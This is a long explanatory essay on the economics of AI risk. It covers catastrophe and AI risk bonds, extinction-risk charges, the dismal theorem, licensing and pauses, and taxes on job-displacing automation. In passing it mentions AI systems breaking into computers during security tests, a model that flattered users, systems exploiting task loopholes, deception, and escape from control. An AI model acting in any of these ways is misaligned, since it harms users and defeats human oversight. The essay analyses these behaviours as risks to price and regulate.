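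The size of the bond limits how much a developer can save by becoming safer. Suppose the annual surcharge ranges from zero for the safest developer to 4% of cover for the riskiest. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by moving from the bottom of the index to the top. The company in the earlier example would need $5 billion of cover for the same move to save the $200 million a year that its safeguard would cost.

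The index would also be hard to check, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare with a safety score, whereas investors can compare credit ratings with thousands of past defaults. The bonds' more useful effect may be to make developers publish information about their risks and let auditors in, since investors wouldn't buy the bonds otherwise.

### Choosing a trigger

Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger and expect early bonds to try several designs.

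| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Effect on the developer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Slow, often years | High, for harm that victims can prove | Strong, because the price depends on its own record |
| Measured event | Fast, days or weeks | Low, unless the event closely tracks the loss | Depends on whether it can influence the measurement |
| Losses across the industry | Months or longer | Better for the total than for any one developer | Weak, because other developers can set it off |

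A bond triggered by a court award would involve all the difficulties of a lawsuit, including proving causation. Investors would also have to leave their money in the collateral account until the case ended.

Reti and Weil's example of a measured event is an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold without human direction. The break-ins during security tests show that this threshold is hard to set. A trigger based on administrator access to a real company's computers could have caused a full payout for an incident that cost little to repair. A threshold high enough to exclude those incidents might also exclude a case where a model gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice without breaking into anything.

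A developer may also control the event that triggers payment. Jamaica can't lower the air pressure in a hurricane to collect on its bond, but OpenAI chose when to withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. If withdrawing a model triggered payment, that decision would have released the money regardless of how much harm the model had caused, and a developer short of cash would have a reason to withdraw a model.

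Leung, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that AI catastrophe bonds don't exist because there is no accepted, measured trigger for payouts. They point out that an outage or a withdrawn model may have little connection with the losses insurers have to pay. They list six ways to cover failures of widely used models and expect bonds to arrive fifth, before a government backstop.

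With an industry-wide trigger, no one has to establish which developer caused a loss, but someone still has to decide whether AI caused it. If the threshold were $5 billion, investors could have lost all their principal or none of it from the Binance theft alone, depending on how much of the $6.3 billion counted as an AI loss. An industry-wide trigger also gives each developer little incentive to reduce its own risk. If five developers were equally risky and one halved its risk, the chance of a payout would fall by only about a tenth.

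A combined design could put the money in escrow after a measured event and release it once a court confirmed liability. That would protect the money from other creditors, but victims would still have to wait for the court to rule.

### AI risk bonds

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar bond for the unpredictable behaviour of current AI systems, such as persistently giving false answers or exploiting loopholes in a task. Each developer would choose a trigger before the bond is sold, and an accredited auditor would rate the system and the trigger. If the trigger was met, victims would receive the investors' money.

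Their mathematical model treats an AI system's impact as a random number, positive for benefit and negative for harm. Investors think it has an average of μ and a spread of s, where a larger s means that they are less sure what the system will do. They lose everything if the impact falls to a threshold, τ, or below. The chance of that is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))

The yield then settles where a risk-averse investor is equally happy with the bond and a safe asset. The table applies the model to a system with an average impact of 0 and a threshold of −12, using a safe return of 4% and a risk-aversion parameter of 1.

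| Investors' uncertainty, s | Chance of losing everything | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 13.5% |

A developer could cut the yield on its bonds from 13.5% to 7.4% by making the system more predictable, or just by publishing enough information to reduce investors' uncertainty from 4 to 3. Raising the average impact from 0 to 4 would have the same effect. Papyshev and colleagues conclude that investors would reward both safety and openness.

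But the developer could get the same reduction by moving the threshold from −12 to −16, which would leave more victims uncompensated without making the system safer. Papyshev and colleagues expect auditors to rate a weak trigger poorly and investors to demand a higher yield. Vague wording might well worry investors, but a clear and very narrow trigger suits them because they are less likely to lose their money. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum standard for triggers, which this design was meant to avoid.

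### What investors know and what else they own

Reti and Weil hope that a bond market would help reveal the price of AI risk. Investors have more money than insurers, but no better data on past disasters. Developers know more about their own risks than either group, so those keenest to sell bonds at a given price may be the ones hiding the most risk. Trout and colleagues argue that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk, and that bonds can't replace standards and audits.

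Papyshev and colleagues reply that investors could rely on auditors' ratings, as they do with ordinary bonds. But the auditors they propose would certify how well a developer manages its risks, without predicting how often disasters will happen. Such ratings may help investors rank two developers, but investors can't use them to work out whether the expected loss is 0.2% or 20%.

Investors also like hurricane bonds because storms have little effect on share prices. Reti and Weil accept that an AI disaster would probably affect them more. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI-related companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT's launch. A pension fund could therefore lose its money in an AI catastrophe bond in the same week that the shares it owns collapsed.

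Reti and Weil suggest that investors in AI catastrophe bonds also bet against technology shares. The bet would help in a disaster but could be costly in a good year. An investor with $10 million in bonds paying 12% would earn $1.2 million. If the investor also bet $10 million against AI shares and the shares rose by 20%, the bet would lose $2 million. The investor would need a higher coupon to make up for that, even if a disaster was no more likely.

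### Is an unsold bond evidence of danger?

A catastrophe bond's yield reflects investors' fear of unfamiliar risks as well as the expected loss. According to Artemis, the spread on Beazley's cyber bonds fell from an average of 10.71 times the expected loss in 2024 to 6.84 times in the December 2025 sale, while the average for all catastrophe bonds that quarter was 2.44 times. Artemis reports that the rating agency AM Best thinks investors may have accepted a lower multiple partly because the insurers disclosed more about their business.

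An AI bond's spread alone would not establish its expected loss. A spread of 14% would imply an expected loss of 5.7% a year at the general multiple of 2.44, but 1.3% at the multiple on Beazley's 2024 bonds.

Reti and Weil say that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest catastrophe was more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. The evidence would be weak, because investors might refuse to buy the bonds even if the danger were low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger is high, and that a bond would go unsold 90% of the time if it is high and 70% of the time if it is low. A failed sale would then raise the chance of high danger only to 24%. A successful sale would be stronger evidence, lowering it to about 8%.

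Comparing developers' bonds would be more informative. If two developers offered bonds with the same trigger, size and length, and investors wanted a 10% return from one and 20% from the other, their unfamiliarity with AI in general couldn't explain the gap. The riskier developer would have a reason to avoid that comparison, so regulators might have to require both to issue bonds.

Nobody had issued an AI catastrophe bond by early December 2026. In September, Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk, described AI risk as a future factor for catastrophe bond investors (Evans, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026). Even cyber bonds had been missing from the tradable market that year, which Evans attributed to insurance market conditions. Beazley returned in November, seeking at least $200 million from a cyber catastrophe bond (Evans, *Beazley returns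 with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026). *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (ProgramBusiness, 2026) describes insurers' plans for data centre bonds, but these concern the sites, not the harm that AI does elsewhere.

Investors in cyber bonds may already bear some AI risk, since an attack that used AI could set off the trigger. Willard (2026) reports in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that the investment firm Man Group thinks the bonds' high thresholds should protect investors even when more capable hacking models become widely available. An AI-assisted attack that cost Beazley $400 million would take nothing from the holders of its Class C bonds. But if AI makes $600 million attacks more common, the risk estimate on which those investors accepted 10.5% is now too low.

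## Harms after which nobody can be compensated

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. A permanent collapse of civilisation might leave survivors, but they couldn't collect on an insurance policy or a catastrophe bond. The punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses would make a developer pay before such a catastrophe, but only if a near miss came first. Otherwise, the state has to charge for the risk in advance or control the activity directly.

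### The argument for charging in advance

The case for pricing extinction in the same way as factory smoke has four premises:

1. The harm has a finite value in money.
2. Someone can estimate the chance that a developer will cause it.
3. The right charge is the value multiplied by the chance.
4. The developer can pay that charge.

If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, a little less than the US Department of Transportation's figure, the total is $80 quadrillion.

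| Yearly chance of extinction | Yearly charge |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | $80 million |
| One in a million | $80 billion |
| One in 10,000 | $8 trillion |
| One in 1,000 | $80 trillion |

Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than two years of the charge for a one-in-a-million risk. For a one-in-10,000 risk, no developer could pay, so the charge would work as a ban. If a ban is the right result, the state could impose one without calculating a charge.

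The charge depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk the state uses. A comment on the forum post *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* cites superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, who put the risk before 2100 at 0.38%. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put it at about 10%. Spread evenly over 77 years, these estimates imply annual charges on the whole industry of $3.9 trillion and $104 trillion, the second of which is close to the world's annual output.

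Individual experts disagree even more. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, who has serious concerns about AI's effects on society, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Averaging their views would produce a charge set almost entirely by the more worried expert. If one expert put the probability at one in a million and another at one in 1,000, the average would be about one in 2,000, and the charge would be $40 trillion.

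The US government's low and high prices for carbon dioxide differed by less than a factor of three, and researchers can narrow that range by studying damage that is already happening. AI has never caused an extinction, so researchers have no past cases to study. Tran describes both the probability and the severity of AI risks as indeterminate, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The second premise is therefore the weakest of the four.

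### From small risks to everyone's death

The figure of $10 million per life comes from how people treat small risks. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and can expect to save one life, but none of them has named a price for certain death.

The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) uses a formula that shows where multiplication stops working. Weitzman assumes that preventing a death is worth about 100 times a person's consumption. With his other assumptions, a person's wellbeing is then 101 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Death counts as zero wellbeing. Wellbeing today is 100, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 101.

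The table applies the formula to a single risk of death. All amounts are percentages of the person's consumption.

| Risk of death | Small-risk value, multiplied up | Most the person would pay to avoid it | Least the person would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One in 1,000 | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| One in 200 | 50% | 33% | 101% |
| One in 100 | 100% | 50% | No sum is enough |

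Multiplying the probability of a loss by its value works well for pricing a one-in-a-million risk. At one in 100, nobody would accept the risk at the resulting price, because even unlimited wealth would add only 1% to a person's wellbeing. The survey's 10% estimate is ten times as high.

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and valuing eight billion lives separately leaves out that loss. Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation per person is presumably much higher than the value of one life. He tries a figure of 1,000 times consumption, which implies that people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% risk of extinction. Multiplying 1,000 by 0.5% would instead give five times their consumption, which they could not pay.

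### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" also describes conditions in which no amount of evidence could settle how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. He developed it for climate change, which worried him most, but his list of comparable dangers included "runaway computer systems".

Suppose each disaster in a series does ten times as much harm as the one before. Each could also be five times rarer than the last in one case, and 20 times rarer in another.

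| Harm | Chance, first case | Expected harm | Chance, second case | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 8 | 1 in 8 million | 0.125 |

In the first case, the total grows without limit as the series includes more disasters, and the rarest disasters matter most. In the second, the total never exceeds 2. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of an event falls only slowly as its size increases.

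Weitzman reaches the first case from three assumptions:

- People have to infer how widely outcomes vary from a limited amount of evidence. They see few extreme events, so they can't rule out very bad ones, and the tail is fat.
- An extra unit of consumption becomes more and more valuable, without limit, as people approach having nothing.
- Nothing they know in advance puts a ceiling on the damage.

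Together, these assumptions mean that people today should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to secure one more unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman doesn't recommend this. He makes the amount finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation dies, and linking that minimum to the value of preventing civilisation's death. But the amount then depends on that value, and a high enough value will dominate the calculation however much evidence people have.

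William Nordhaus, another climate economist, responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and developed his criticisms in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He argues that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and society has an unlimited aversion to losing everything. A society with that aversion would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit, but real societies accept small risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

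He also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the harm they would do shouldn't affect how much to spend on prevention. This objection is weaker for AI, because developers can choose not to build a system.

Nordhaus tested how fat the tail is by studying falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The worst falls were rare enough that the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than they normally appear to be. This is weak evidence about extinction, because no fall in the data came close to it. Nordhaus concludes that other possible disasters, including "robotic enslavement", justify careful attention to extreme events.

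In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same kind of wellbeing formula in his own climate models. If that formula gives absurd answers for extreme losses, then conclusions about them depend on a formula that nobody can test. That reply is persuasive and applies equally to an extinction tax. Nordhaus is right that the tax need not be infinite, but the state can't use evidence to determine which finite amount to charge.

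### Paying people before the disaster

An insurer could charge very little for cover against human extinction, because nobody would survive to make a claim. In *Apocalypse insurance*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares therefore argues that AI developers should pay premiums to the people whose lives they risk, while those people are still alive. If each life is valued at $10 million, a developer that created a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing everyone would pay each person on Earth $10 a year.

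This would compensate the people who bear the risk, unlike a tax that goes to the treasury. Soares argues that imposing a risk without being able to pay for it is an indirect form of theft, which even a strict libertarian should oppose. He was arguing about what developers owe other people, not proposing a finished policy.

A market would struggle to set the premium, because anyone who bet on extinction and won could never collect. Requiring everyone's consent would also fail, because a single person who refused at any price could block the project. One reader who replied to Soares would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million now, but would refuse it at any price if already worth $50 million. An official could override the refusals and choose a premium, but would need the same uncertain estimates that a tax authority would.

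Another objection is that the premium counts only the harm. Suppose a project has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, which is an expected cost of $8 trillion, but would also give other people $10 trillion of medical benefits that the developer could never charge for. An $8 trillion premium would stop the project, even though on these figures it is worth $2 trillion more than it costs. If the state charges developers for the harm they do to others, it should also credit them for benefits like these.

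But the developer would have a strong incentive to exaggerate those benefits. It might promise people a larger share of the wealth it expects to create, which costs it nothing today. A comment on *Apocalypse insurance* adds that people who had lost out to AI might not keep such a share for long, even if they held it as stock in AI companies. Waiting may also preserve most of the benefit. If two years of safety work would halve the risk, waiting that long would lose only two years of medical benefits.

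### Charges or limits

The state can limit the amount of a dangerous activity instead of charging for it. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a limit does better. A charge and a limit could produce the same result if the regulator knew everything, but the results differ when companies know their costs and the regulator doesn't.

Suppose the regulator wants developers to cut back on dangerous training runs. For small uncertainties about cost, the advantage of a charge over a limit is approximately:

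Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

- Δ is society's expected gain from using a charge instead of a limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
- σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of what one more unit of cutback costs.
- C″ is how much that cost rises with each further unit. It is positive.
- B″ is how much the benefit of one more unit changes with each further unit. It is negative, because the first units of cutback prevent the most damage.

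If damage rises steeply with the number of dangerous runs, B″ is a large negative number. Suppose C″ is 2 and each unit of cutback costs developers 2 more than the regulator expected.

| | Damage rises gently (B″ = −1) | Damage rises steeply (B″ = −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cutback, given the true cost | 0.67 units below plan | 0.17 units below plan |
| Cutback under the charge | 1 unit below plan | 1 unit below plan |
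| Cutback under the limit | As planned | As planned |
| Δ, if σ² is 4 | +0.5 | −4 |

The charge comes closer than the limit to the best result when damage rises gently, but not when it rises steeply. Most economists prefer a carbon tax for this reason, according to Hill's *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* (2024). Climate damage depends on the total stock of carbon dioxide, so one more tonne does much the same harm as the last. Weitzman's example of steeply rising damage is river pollution at the level that just makes the water unfit for swimming. He thought it unwise to "fool around" with prices in an emergency.

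Advanced AI would be like the river if one more increase in ability could take a system beyond human control. A developer that valued the increase more than the regulator expected would pay the charge and go ahead, but a limit would stop the developer.

But nobody knows where that point is. If it were equally likely to be at any of the next 100 increases, each would add one percentage point of risk. Expected damage would rise evenly, and the formula would no longer favour a limit. With damage of $80 quadrillion, however, the charge for each increase would be $800 trillion, so the choice between a charge and a limit would hardly matter.

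Uncertainty about the size of the damage is not in itself a reason to prefer a limit to a charge. It drops out of Weitzman's formula because it affects both equally, unless damage and cost tend to be high at the same time. Hill also notes that Weitzman assumed the regulator could assign probabilities to the possible costs and damages, but those probabilities are missing for extinction.

Weitzman mentions a practical advantage of direct rules that may matter more. It is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of a mine, but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that a developer keeps a dangerous model off the internet, but couldn't measure whether the yearly risk of extinction is one in a million or two in a million.

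### Slower adoption when harm is irreversible

Acemoglu and Lensman instead study how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so it is best to start with the sectors where the harm would be smallest and add the others later.

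Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. The tax that corrects this in one sector is:

Tax = μ × λ × η × (δ − γ) × Q ÷ (ρ − g)

- μ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous.
- λ is the yearly rate at which disaster would arrive if it is.
- η is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- δ is the yearly damage to society after a disaster, and γ is the part that the company bears, both per unit of Q.
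- Q is the quality of the new technology, which equals the sector's output in this example.
- ρ is the yearly rate at which society discounts the future, and g is the technology's growth rate.

In the numerical example, μ is 20%, λ is 5%, η is 50% and ρ is 4%. For a sector where δ is 4 and γ is 2, the tax is 71% of the sector's output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the tax is 500% of output, and full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40.

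Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage once nobody can withdraw it, and because the future gains are so large that a short delay gives up little of their total value. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

The tax has to differ between sectors, because a single rate delays adoption in every sector but can't stop the most dangerous ones from adopting first if their companies bear little of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the state can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait until a set date.

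The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, since Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median from the 2022 survey. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) assumes instead that people learn by using it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, he finds that faster adoption may then be best, especially if it can be reversed. Extinction can't be reversed, so his argument is much stronger for office software than for a system that might escape control.

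Even in the disaster that Acemoglu and Lensman model, the economy keeps running and people remain to bear the losses. They acknowledge that their way of weighing damage against output may not suit existential risk. Their model supports caution about irreversible harm better than it supports any particular tax on extinction risk.

### Licences, thresholds and pauses

The case for requiring a licence before a developer trains or releases a system is strongest where a mistake could be both enormous and permanent. A charge on the licensed activity could still pay for inspectors or give the developer a reason to reduce the remaining risk, but paying it should not entitle the developer to exceed what the licence allows.

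Licensing doesn't avoid the problem of valuing human survival. Suppose a regulator approves a project worth $50 billion to society at a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but refuses the same project at one in 100,000. Those decisions imply that the regulator values human survival at between $5 quadrillion and $50 quadrillion. But the regulator doesn't have to choose an exact figure, and can ask for better evidence before deciding.

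A licensing threshold has to use something officials can check before any harm occurs, such as the computing power used in training or a model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. Neither Weitzman's formula nor Acemoglu and Lensman's model shows where to set it. They also don't justify licensing every chatbot, since most AI systems can't plausibly cause irreversible harm on this scale.

A pause is worthwhile if it gives people time to learn something or build a safeguard. If researchers spend a year finding a reliable way to detect deception in a model, developers can use it on every later system. If they learn nothing, the pause postpones both the risk and the benefits. The end of a pause should therefore depend on test results or working safeguards, with a date for reviewing whether the pause is still useful.

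A pause in one country also does less good if developers elsewhere carry on. Tran notes that no single state could remedy catastrophic AI harms. Countries that agreed on a common limit would still need a way to check that nobody was secretly exceeding it.

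## Lost jobs and lower wages

People who lose their jobs to AI can still receive compensation, and their old payslips show roughly what they have lost. But as Faivre and Cen point out, replacing labour is not in itself an external cost.

Suppose a company pays a translator $50,000 a year. An AI system can do the same work for $20,000, and the translator finds another job at $35,000. The company gains $30,000 a year and the translator loses $15,000, so together they are $15,000 better off. Half of the company's gain is money the translator loses, which is a pecuniary effect like the older shopkeeper's loss when a cheaper shop opened. The other half is new value, because the AI uses $20,000 of chips and electricity and frees the translator to do other work worth $35,000. A tax high enough to stop the company from switching to AI would prevent that $15,000 gain.

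If the translator finds no other work, the company still gains $30,000 but the translator loses the whole $50,000. Unless the translator values the free time, together they are $20,000 worse off, because the AI used $20,000 of resources to do work the translator was available to do.

### When effects through prices matter

In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the effects people have on one another through prices can be inefficient when people lack information or can't buy insurance against the risks they face. Suppose ten workers each earn $50,000. AI will replace one of them, who will then earn $20,000, and will lower prices enough to save each of the ten $3,500 a year. If they could insure one another, each would pay $3,000 to cover the $30,000 in lost pay and end up $500 better off. Without insurance, each has a nine in ten chance of gaining $3,500 and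 a one in ten chance of losing $26,500. A cautious worker would refuse that gamble, even though the average result is a $500 gain.

The fact that some people lose does not prove this kind of inefficiency. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, notes that a proof needs a benchmark for welfare and for what is feasible. A government may be no better than an insurer at telling which workers are at risk.

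Some displaced workers can't borrow while they retrain. A bookkeeper with savings might take a year-long course and then earn $45,000, while one without savings might have to accept the first job offered, at $30,000. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) found that companies automate too much when displaced workers are short of credit, because the companies ignore the cost to those workers. Retraining loans would directly supply the credit they lack. Slowing automation makes more sense if the state can't get such loans to them.

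Governments also lose payroll tax when wages fall. American employers and workers together pay a 15.3% tax on most wages, so the government loses about $2,300 a year when the translator's pay drops from $50,000 to $35,000. Faivre and Cen add that spending on unemployment benefits and retraining may also rise. But the government can tax the company's extra profit, so total revenue may rise or fall.

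### Layoffs that reduce other companies' sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that displacement harms other employers too, because laid-off workers buy less. Their model works as follows, using one of their sets of illustrative figures:

1. Seven identical companies pay 100 for each task a worker does. AI can do it for 30, which saves 70.
2. A displaced worker recovers 30 of the lost 100 from a new job or benefits.
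3. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the remaining loss of 70 reduces the industry's sales by 35.
4. All seven companies share that loss equally. The company that automated loses 5 and its rivals lose 30 between them.
5. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others. The easiest costs almost nothing to convert and the hardest costs 100.

Each company weighs the saving of 70 against its own lost sales of 5, so it automates every task that costs less than 65 to convert. If the seven acted together, they would count their combined lost sales of 35 and automate only tasks that cost less than 35 to convert.

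| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per 100 of original wages | Workers' income per 100 of original wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Companies act together | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Companies compete | 65% | +1.6 | 54.5 |

Competition leaves both owners and workers worse off than if all companies held back. But no company gains by holding back alone, and a voluntary agreement would collapse because each member would profit by breaking it.

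Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax of 30 per automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose. Companies would then stop automating at 35%. Their profits would rise to 6.1 only if the state returned the tax revenue to them, but the displaced workers would then go uncompensated.

In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. If they spent half of each 70 saved on them, as workers do with their wages, they would replace the missing 35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and conclude that owners' spending would probably shrink the problem without removing it.

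Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's treatment of prices is a more serious weakness. In their basic model, weaker demand lowers prices but not the amount each company sells. The 30 that rivals lose is therefore money that their customers save, so it is again a pecuniary effect. The model counts profits and wages in money but leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices, a limitation the researchers acknowledge when they consider AI that raises output. Layoffs that weaken demand do more lasting damage if falling sales leave people and equipment idle, as in a recession. Even then, a central bank can often revive spending by cutting interest rates.

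*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where sales fall because fees for AI go to a supplier outside it. Suppose a design studio with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and has a payroll of 100. An automated studio produces less valuable work and keeps 70 cents, but its payroll is 40. Local sales per studio are 320 if all the other studios keep their teams and 280 if the others all automate.

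| One studio's profit | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its team | 188 | 152 |
| Automates | 184 | 156 |

Each studio does best by copying the others, so the region can settle with all studios automated or with all keeping their teams. Every studio earns more when all keep their teams. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated companies pay those with teams until the teams have returned. The payments then stop, so no permanent tax is needed. Their measure of welfare covers the region's workers and the owners of its service companies but not the AI supplier, so a national government would also have to count the supplier's gains.

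### How many jobs AI has replaced

The tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. The table shows how the tax in their example changes when only that figure varies.

| Share of lost income recovered | Tax per automated task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43 |
| 30% | 30 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 100% | 0 |
| 120% | Subsidy of 9 |

Workers displaced in the past have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, which is evidence against the bottom two rows. The evidence about AI is more limited. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite press reports that technology companies laid off over 100,000 people in 2025 and gave AI as a main reason in more than half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. Such statements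 are weak evidence of the cause, since companies may cite AI because investors would rather hear about it than about weak sales or earlier overhiring. The 2025 layoffs are also few compared with the more than a million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

Payroll records are better evidence of lost jobs than estimates of how many jobs are exposed to AI. Using these records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. One estimate of exposure is that language models could affect some of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, but a model that can do part of a job has not necessarily replaced anyone.

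In March 2026 Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judged that job displacement had not yet reached the scale at which the effect they describe would show up as falling profits. In July Bayraktar combined American data on AI adoption, wages, share ownership and spending, and placed the economy near the boundary between a scenario in which automation raises long-run consumption and one in which it lowers it. The placement is a rough indication, because Bayraktar chose several of the model's important parameters to illustrate those scenarios. Most of the underlying evidence also predates the AI systems that companies were using by late 2026, and it is too thin to support a precise tax rate.

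### What economists find about robot taxes

Most robot tax calculations aim to reduce inequality, not to price an external cost, and they usually produce low rates. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) models machines that replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. In the model, the state wants to help routine workers but can see only incomes, not occupations. If it is generous to everyone on a low income, some better-paid people will work fewer hours to qualify. Taxing robots raises routine wages relative to other wages, which makes it easier to help routine workers without that side effect.

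In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero, because the workers who were too old to change occupation have retired. Future governments would be tempted to keep the tax, which would give young people less reason to learn other skills. Rebelo and colleagues reject Bill Gates's argument that a robot tax should replace lost revenue from taxes on wages, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

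The result in favour of a robot tax may not carry over to AI that replaces programmers and lawyers. If such AI lowered high wages more than low ones, it would narrow the wage gap that the tax is meant to narrow, and the same reasoning could support a subsidy instead.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, calculate a tax on robots of 3.78% to 6.42%. They base it on measurements of how industrial robots changed American wages at different income levels, rather than on a model of each occupation. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, gives the range in the published version as 1% to 3.7%. Across the two ranges, the tax on a $100,000 robot would be $1,000 to about $6,400. Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may then have less effect on inequality.

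### Removing a subsidy or adding a penalty

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Suppose a worker costs an employer 100, including 25 in tax, and would be just as well off doing something untaxed as working for the other 75. Software that does the same job costs 95, including 5 in tax. The employer saves 5 by switching, but the state loses 20, so everyone together is 15 worse off. The lost tax revenue is a real cost here because the tax system led the employer to choose the method that costs more before tax (90 rather than 75).

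Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. In their main model, an automation tax is unnecessary at those rates. If existing taxes can't change, they recommend an automation tax of 10.15%, under which companies would automate a task only if it cut their costs by more than that. This tax would prevent the switch in the example, which saves only 5%. They estimate that it would raise employment by 1.14%, while adopting the best labour and capital rates would raise it by 4.02%.

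Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the 2025 tax law cut the rate on a corporation's new investment in ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%, and on equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%. If the corporation borrows all the money for the software, the rate is −23.3%, which is a subsidy. These estimates aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, which used a different method. A company that pays for AI by the token benefits less directly, because it deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, as it does wages. The developer gets the tax breaks on chips and research and may pass on some of the savings through lower prices.

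Governments can end a tax preference for automation without deciding which software counts as AI or which layoffs it caused. South Korea's so-called robot tax was a reduction in a tax credit for investment in automation. Governments can also reduce the preference by taxing wages less, which gives companies no reason to move abroad but leaves a budget shortfall. To levy a special automation tax, officials have to identify the tasks that machines have taken over, and the tax penalizes automation if it more than offsets the preference.

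The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that the case against automation ignores what people do after a machine replaces them. A cashier displaced by a self-checkout may move to more useful work. This objection is good only where new jobs are easy to find.

### Courts, private insurance and public insurance

Courts don't compensate people for losses caused by lawful competition. In an English case of 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. They lost because the rival had done nothing unlawful. Otherwise, anyone who offered a better or cheaper service could expect to be sued. American employers can also generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but not to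 compensate workers for the loss of their careers.

A private insurer would struggle to sell insurance against losing a job to AI. Workers who already knew that software would replace their team would be the most eager to buy it. Once insured, they would have less reason to find a new job quickly. Losses would also be correlated, because one new model could replace a large share of a country's customer-support workers at once.

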